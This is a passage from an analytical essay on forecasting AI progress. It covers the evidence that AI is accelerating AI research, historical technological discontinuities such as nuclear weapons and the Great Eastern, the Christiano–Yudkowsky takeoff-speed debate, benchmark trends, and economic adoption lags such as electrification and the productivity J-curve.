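Yudkowsky replied that the thesis method works because the next thesis resembles the earlier ones. He thought a machine that rewrites its own design resembles nothing earlier, so a forecaster has to reason from how the process works. But he also relied on a past case, the evolution of the human brain. Evolution made it about three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's without redesigning it from scratch, and the result was language, science and spaceflight. He took this as evidence that returns to better minds don't shrink quickly. Hanson thought people succeeded largely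 by passing on what they learned, which is also a shared process. He distrusted abstract theories that nobody had tested on other cases.

Each of them had a past that suited his forecast, and there are many more to choose from. Someone who expects little can point to the decades of failed predictions about AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the Internet among the events that came closest to a singularity. He concludes that none was a singularity, because societies eventually absorbed them all. But people were still the ones having ideas after every event on his list, so the list can't show what happens when they aren't. Yudkowsky's case does involve a new kind of mind, but it is a single case and took millions of years.

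Past cases are useful for a forecast when they share the cause of the thing being forecast. Earlier technologies are a good guide to how fast hospitals will change their procedures because of AI, since the hospitals and their habits are much the same, but a poor guide to how fast machines will improve machines. A forecaster can use different past cases for the two questions without contradiction, but has to say which question a predicted date is for.

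### Taking a date from a trend that is due to break

Anyone who extends a curve to predict when the break will come must trust past trends up to that date. Vinge's approach was coherent because he trusted the hardware trend until the break and discarded it only afterwards. But this requires the conditions behind the trend to last until the predicted date, and in AI research they are already changing. If AI systems now write much of the code for new AI systems, the trend in AI progress includes some of the feedback that is supposed to end it.

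The AI Futures Project acknowledges this difficulty but still extrapolates from trends. Its first model extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, nobody knows what length would amount to replacing human programmers, and people who disagree about whether the trend will speed up forecast very different dates. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how many times as fast programmers work with AI, minus one, so that zero means no help. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast, the figure is 0.5. After four doublings it is 8, which means they work nine times as fast.

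Small changes in an extrapolated trend move the forecast date a long way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in a single quarter. These forecasters are betting on which past trend will hold. They don't contradict themselves by doing so, since they never claim that the past is useless.

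The claim that the past is no guide is also a poor reason to expect dramatic change. If we had no guide, a century of stagnation would be as reasonable a forecast as explosive growth within a month. Distrusting past trends removes a reason to expect steady growth, but expecting sudden change requires another premise.

The best arguments for a break in history themselves rely on past data. Their estimates of r, the return to research, come from decades in which human researchers improved software. Cunningham and colleagues say they use data on human effort to calibrate the effects of AI effort, which assumes that machines will meet the same returns as people did. These arguments therefore use one past trend, the return to research, to predict the end of another, the steady growth of the economy. Thorstad also relies on past returns to research but interprets them differently. The two sides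 disagree about how large r is and how long it will last, which is easier to investigate than whether history is a guide.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic publishes more than any other laboratory about using AI to build AI. *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote all their code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents, programs that write and edit whole files on their own. According to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

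OpenAI's researchers also rely more and more on agents. A company chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart measures an input, and heavy spending can mean that the agents are valuable or wasteful.

Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic are smaller the closer they get to measuring actual progress. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. The latest outside estimate, from November, is that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as it used to be.

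Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, and estimate that AI software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold (e-fold) increase in efficiency. The feedback can therefore sustain acceleration if each point of capability raises research productivity by at least about 15 per cent (1/6.5).

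The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity, which is below the threshold.

That result is fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last ten points, each would have added about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. The threshold depends on how fast the software is improving. The paper also cites an estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9. A lower estimate in the same paper, a 2.5-fold improvement each year, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The paper describes its calibration as very rough,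 and it can't yet settle whether the laboratories are above or below the threshold.

Two people writing for METR in 2026 say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also say arguments about "recursive self-improvement" don't get resolved because people use the phrase differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to its own development, while others mean only growth faster than exponential or development with no humans involved. It has already happened by the loosest definition but not by the strictest.

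In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Even then, each generation could still be harder to build than the last.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples, because such agents have so far mostly taken the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, automation would bring a burst of improvements followed by a stall. In one experiment, METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made 82 improvements that together cut the training time 33-fold, and people had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one per cent of speed. Each model started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to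 $10,000, but the agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

The November estimate has led some forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. All of the post's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave only an even chance of it before 2029.

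A doubled pace isn't yet an explosion, because a rise in c can double the pace without any change in p. If p is 0.5 and c suddenly doubles, growth jumps from 10 to 20 per cent a year, then falls back to 10 per cent over ten years, by which time capability has quadrupled. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same distinction from a fuller model, in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. In the model, companies that share their improvements can also be self-amplifying as a group when none of them is on its own.

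Other readers of the November estimate are more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and cautions that some people are overreacting. It also argues that the laboratories had been saying much the same for months, so forecasters who changed their forecasts now were correcting an old mistake. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using OpenAI's internal records to argue that the length of real research tasks the company's AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

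Both findings could be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Machines can check their own work on narrow tasks, so they may speed up those parts of AI research while still failing at long, messy projects. The feedback would then speed up progress on some measures of AI but have little effect on economic output.

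The laboratories could settle much of this most quickly by publishing how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, along with how fast their software is improving. Outsiders could then estimate r directly. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what the laboratories spend running AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

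## How often has a technology broken sharply with its own past trend?

We can't yet tell from the return to research whether AI will break with its trend, but the history of other technologies gives some idea of how common such breaks are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years collecting cases where it suspected a jump. It found ten events in which some measure of a technology moved more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Measures of AI progress are rising faster than before, but so far they show no jump that large.

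### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an invented example. A record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years "large".

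Whether an advance counts as a jump depends heavily on the past rate it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers normally assumed a straight line or an exponential and didn't search for a curve that fitted better. They needed at least two earlier data points to calculate a rate. After two jumps in a row, they compared later points with a new, faster trend. If a measure stood still for a century and then caught up with its old trend line in a single step, they didn't count that as a jump.

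A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. When the data are sparse or noisy, a new point can fall far from the best guess without being surprising. Most of the jumps were not robust. The table gives the number that were in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

| | More than ten years | More than a hundred years |
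|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with a robust jump | 16 | 12 |

The 14 large robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, a German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

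### An explosive and a ship

Over about a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings that would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Other reasonable ways of drawing the old trend still give more than 3,000 years.

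Whether nuclear weapons broke sharply with the past trend depends on the measure. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Producing one more Fat Man cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and including the cost of the factories brings the early bombs to about $111,000 a ton. The TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, so the comparison favors the older weapons. Even so, nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power in 1946, let alone thousands of years ahead of the price trend. They became cheaper later, and an American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons implies about $400 a ton.

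The *Great Eastern* is a less certain case. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the trend in the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead, and the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of that trend.

Warship size had followed something close to a hyperbola, not an exponential. Von Foerster fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and the one for warships reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and every jump of more than ten years in the warships' own record disappears. The hyperbola then failed, as von Foerster's did. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a larger ship, on many measures, for four decades.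 A forecaster in 1860 who used the hyperbola because it fit the past better would have found the ship unremarkable, but would have made a much worse forecast for 1870 than one who used the exponential.

Some famous breakthroughs did not break sharply with past trends. Syphilis was one of penicillin's main uses, but American deaths from syphilis were already falling fast, and the steepest drop came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. The previous drug also worked, though it was horrible to take, and it had replaced mercury and deliberate infection with malaria. Breech-loading rifles didn't produce a jump either, because other guns of the time could already fire about as fast.

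### What base rate does this give?

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions. Many came from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora and from a reward it offered for examples, and the researchers found others by searching images for graphs with abrupt steps. They kept the cases for which they could find data. About a third of the resulting trends had a large robust jump. The group treats that share as something like an upper limit for technologies in general, though the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. The ten events are also less varied than they look, since four of them involve getting something across the Atlantic quickly.

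Grace's two averages lead to quite different forecasts. A trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump in any given year, which implies about a 1 per cent chance in the next decade. But such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. AI is making a lot of progress in a few years, so the second figure seems more relevant to whether the step to human-level AI will be a jump. That figure is an upper limit, though, and it averages over technologies such as pyramids, bridges and cotton gins.

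The study's other finding may matter more for AI. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that somebody should check, but it suggests that a jump is often the first sign of a faster trend.

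The land speed record shows that a trend can also change pace without a jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the record's annual rise increased about ninetyfold, from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the overall average, so a search for jumps alone would have missed the acceleration.

### Does a worse version come first?

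In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect few jumps. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would be almost as useful, so it would already be transforming the world when the better one arrived.

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff assumes that people will pursue profit. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano expects somebody to take that opportunity. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared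 with roughly 3 per cent now, so even a "slow" takeoff would break with all of economic history.

AI Impacts' data partly support his argument that a feature can change abruptly if nobody is trying to improve it, while a technology's overall usefulness tends to improve steadily because everybody is working on it. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The gun that shelled Paris fits his account well. It sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target as large as a city. Engineers could perhaps have built it earlier if anyone had wanted one. The evidence on overall value is thin, though, because only three trends measured it. They showed no jumps, but jumps would also have been hardest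 to detect in those trends.

Nuclear weapons are the hard case for Christiano's view because nobody used a weak one first. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists did not think such weapons plausible until about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's economic output on them. The size of the reward may explain why there were no intermediate steps. If people know from the start that a project will succeed only after enormous spending, they have little reason to spend a small amount each year.

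In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's essay paragraph by paragraph. He accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology always comes first, but thinks that version may be nearly useless. His main example is again the human brain, since chimpanzees share most of its machinery but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He also notes that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares this kind of jump to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

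His most precise example is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost identical. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, fewer than one in 20,000 is left after 10,000 rounds. If it leads to 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes this discontinuity from the one in the table of explosives. The bomb's power came from the energy in atomic nuclei, which is so much greater than the energy in chemical bonds that the bomb would have been a jump even without a threshold. An AI that improves itself could have a threshold like the pile's, for the reasons that make the exponent on feedback so important, without drawing on a vastly greater source of power as the bomb did.

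Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are weaker. He asks which earlier company had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. But customers choose the biggest shop for reasons that have little to do with technology, so a gap in value between companies is poor evidence of a gap between their inventions.

The transatlantic flight of 1919, which is on AI Impacts' list, is better evidence for him. Aeroplanes had gradually been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this didn't affect the measure people cared about, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, until one could fly the whole way. The record then roughly quadrupled.

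Grace draws a more hopeful lesson from the ballistic missile, which broke the same record in the same way. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the record would leap as soon as a rocket had the range. But this kind of forecast requires knowing the threshold, as everyone in 1950 knew the width of the Atlantic, and nobody knows how much ability a machine needs before it can improve itself without help.

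Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until a superhuman AI abruptly ends it, partly because regulations would stop weaker systems from changing the economy much. Christiano also expects smooth progress today, so Yudkowsky's position is hard to test in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so the two men are closer than their argument suggests.

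### AI's trend since 2023

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump of ten years in either. Computer chess improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, whose success at labelling images in 2012 persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, was a few years ahead of the trend in earlier contest results, which covered only two years.

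A broader measure is the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, the combined scale that Cunningham and colleagues used, which can compare models even after an individual test has become too easy. In an earlier edition of the index, the highest score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3.4 points a year. Then the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, raised it to 135.9 in September 2024. At the old rate, that 5.9-point gain would have taken about 21 months. It took three, which put the index about a year and a half ahead of its earlier trend.

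That is the largest departure from trend in the index, and it is barely larger than the error in the scores. In Epoch AI's current table, o1-mini, the model behind the jump, scores 136.6, with a 90 per cent interval of 133.0 to 138.0. That five-point range equals a year and a half of progress at the old rate. In the earlier edition, o1-mini's successor, o1, reached 142.3 in December, and treating the two releases as one jump from June's record gives a jump of about three years' progress. Later records are closer to the trend; in the current table, o3 arrived about six weeks early, in April 2025.

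These calculations must use scores from a single edition, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as it adds tests. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now gives a score of 122 to the model that previously had 125.8, and lists the latest record as 174.

At the current rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on this index would be 140 points, while the entire rise from GPT-4 to the latest record is 52. So it means little that AI has never passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That threshold suits technologies that improve slowly over centuries, such as explosives before 1945, where ten years of progress is almost nothing. In AI, a model that arrived two years early could shock everyone and still fall short of it.

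The slope has clearly changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and other models by 6. The two dates differ because there are few record-setting models near the change, so either could be right.

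A lasting change of slope matters more than a one-off jump of the size seen so far. If a score grows by 7 points a year, a single 10-point jump puts it 10 points above its old trend for good. If its growth instead speeds up to 14 points a year, it passes the score that jumped within a year and a half and is 60 points ahead of it after ten years. The AI Impacts method would report the jump but could easily miss the faster growth, as it did with the jet cars. The index has risen in a fairly straight line since its bend, so this is not yet the runaway that Good described.

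### New tests and long tasks

Scores on single tests look much more dramatic. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

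In March there was no earlier trend for the next result to break. By September there were two earlier points, the minimum for AI Impacts' method, but whether Astra was ahead of the trend depends on the curve drawn through them. On a straight line, the score rose by about 7 points a month from March to July, which makes Astra about three months early. On an exponential, the score multiplied by 60 in those four months, so Astra is behind schedule because the score only doubled by September. Two points can't show which curve is right.

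People also design such tests so that current models fail them. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero, and a model that improves steadily will seem to shoot up as it passes through the range of difficulty the test covers. After that, the score cannot rise above 100, however much the model improves. Scores also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9 per cent on the same test, using OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. The two September scores differ by 37 points, which is more than the whole gain since July.

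METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, because a task can always be longer. The length of task that a model completes half the time rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Epoch finds that the horizon's growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, a smaller change than in Epoch's own index. The horizon doubled 1.75 times between GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 and the February result. This was slightly less than predicted by the 89-day doubling time that METR had measured since 2024, but the February result came about five months earlier than METR's slower average since 2019 would predict. With a doubling time of four months, a jump of ten years' progress would multiply the horizon by a billion, turning 16 hours into about two million years.

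METR's test set contains too few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR called its results above 16 hours unreliable. It listed the next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, only as "at least" 16 hours. A model that could finish a project lasting months would have received the same entry, so the chart would not have shown such a jump.

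## Why should the adoption of earlier technologies anchor expectations about AI?

METR's chart, like other measures of AI progress, records what a model can do in a test. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that a technology changes society only when people put it to use, and that this usually takes decades even if the technology improves quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

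### From a model to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between an idea in a laboratory and its effects on society. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some obstacles that slow it.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
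| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The law professor Paul Ohm gives a legal example in a 2026 review for Jotwell. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it throughout their work is diffusion, or adoption. A firm that takes five years to change how it works will take five years even if the model improves every month.

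Reliability is a large part of the difference between a model and a product. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a job right 95 per cent of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. It will complete a twenty-step job correctly only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. On a test of single steps, the worst and best of these agents are less than five points apart, but a company could leave only the best one unsupervised. (Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the example is too harsh on them.)

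Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

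A 2026 study across several hospitals found the second version of the sepsis tool much better at telling septic patients from others, with scores of 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, which reviews that study and eleven other cases of AI in medicine, attributes the trouble to decisions that hospitals fail to make beforehand, such as who must act on a warning and who answers for an error. Without those decisions, clinicians dismiss the alerts and work around them, even if the model is accurate. So a better model didn't remove the delay, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although the obstacle is now more the way hospitals work than the tool's accuracy.

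Limits on adoption can also slow the technology itself. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in only a few hours by playing against itself, because a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but each round could put only slightly more cars on the road, in slightly harder conditions, and the process took more than two decades.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They were puzzled that people found their view more convincing after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make it less convincing. Most evidence about benchmarks therefore can't count against their argument, which can be tested only by evidence about how AI is used and the effects of that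 use.

They don't claim to know what those effects will be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor think he was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about how society would respond, and they report that Kokotajlo agrees.

### Electricity in the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* estimates that electricity took nearly forty years to show up in the statistics.

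Electric motors supplied 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929, according to Beger's *The Installation Trap*. Total factor productivity, the output that factories get from a given amount of labour and capital, barely grew between 1899 and 1919. Over the next decade it grew by 5.3 per cent a year, enough to raise output by two thirds without any extra workers or machines.

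Factories gained little from electricity at first because many owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else alone. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built factories several storeys high and arranged machines around the shafts. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

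The big gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then do without drive shafts, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work and repair one without stopping the others. But this meant designing a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. David found that the first industries to switch were those already expanding and building new plants, such as tobacco, metal goods and vehicles. Electricity from central power stations also had to become cheap, and engineers had to learn how to design factories around it.

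David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity after 1919. Assembly lines also spread in the 1920s, and electric motors made them easier to build, so the two causes are hard to separate. A single case also can't show that every technology must take forty years to raise productivity.

### Have the lags become shorter?

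In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach each of 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

Forecasts based on past adoption can therefore differ widely. A forecaster who uses the average lag will expect AI to take 45 years to reach the typical country. One who extends the trend toward shorter lags will expect a technology invented a century after the average one to arrive 43 years sooner, only two years after its invention. The trend can't continue much further without the lag becoming negative, but language models fit it well. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release.

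Comin and Hobijn's lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, but it can be decades before many people there use it much. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how intensively people use them. The forty years of electrification were mostly about intensive use, which is also what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Shorter arrival lags are good evidence that AI will reach people quickly, but much weaker evidence that firms will reorganise around it quickly.

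### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to redesign its processes around the system. Output falls to 90 units a day with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. The firm is investing in the new processes just as it would in a machine, but official statistics largely omit them because nobody sells them.

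When the redesign is finished, the ten workers return to production and output rises to 120. Measured productivity has jumped by a third from its low point, although the firm is only 20 per cent more productive than when it started. On a graph over time, the dip and rise look like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software, and estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure.

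The J-curve makes it hard to test whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI would fit either a technology with modest effects or one with enormous effects that firms are still preparing to use. The difference should show up in the firms that adopted AI first, since their productivity should turn upwards before everyone else's.

### An anchored forecast

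*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates a modest productivity gain from AI. It uses a result from the economist Charles Hulten, which here means that the economy's productivity gain equals the share of its work that AI takes over or assists, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues |
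| Part of it that is profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of the costs | about 53% | National statistics |

Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work that AI would affect, about 4.6 per cent. The other two give a saving of a little over 14 per cent on that work. Multiplying these results gives a 0.66 per cent rise in productivity over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and AI may help less with harder ones.

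The inputs are now out of date. The 27 per cent is the average of a 40 per cent time saving on writing tasks and a 14 per cent gain among customer support workers, both measured with AI systems from before mid-2023. The 23 per cent is probably too low for language models, because it comes from a field in which firms often had to pay for a system built for one task. The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one doubles the result. Doubling the first three gives 5.3 per cent over ten years, or about half a percentage point a year.

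In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Their median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. They also calculated that if AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in the 1920s or information technology did around 2000, the gain is between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. Forecasting from history therefore doesn't necessarily mean expecting small effects, since this comparison gave a larger gain than Acemoglu's tally of tasks.

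In November 2025, Anthropic applied Hulten's result to time savings that its own model had estimated from users' conversations, and got 1.8 points a year. In January 2026, it accounted for tasks the model fails to complete, and the estimate fell to about one point. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, but the size of the correction shows how much a capable model's failures can reduce the estimated gain.

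All these estimates fall far short of a break in history. An extra 1.8 points would roughly double recent American growth, whereas even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would require the world economy to grow by about 19 per cent a year. But the formula can't produce a break, because it only measures how much cheaper existing work becomes. The same limit applies in Quiggin's example of a firm whose computing makes up 2 per cent of its costs. Acemoglu considered whether AI would speed up science and concluded that this was unlikely to matter much within ten years. His forecast therefore assumes no intelligence explosion in that period, so it can't be evidence against one.

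### Objections that shorten the lag

Some objections to the anchor imply that AI will go through the same stages as electricity did, only faster. A forecaster who accepts these objections should still use earlier technologies as a guide but expect a shorter lag. Other objections imply that AI could change the world without waiting for people to adopt it, in which case earlier technologies are the wrong reference class.

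Software reaches its users at once, whereas electricity needed wires and motors. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster, but argue that people do not necessarily use a product just because it is available. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

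"Slightly" seems an understatement. Factory owners spent decades installing motors, and if they had all received motors overnight, some of the redesign would surely have started sooner. But the redesign would still have taken time.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan without anyone's permission. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey from about the same time in which 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis,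 up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The surveys must have asked very different questions or reached very different doctors, and neither is a good basis for a forecast.

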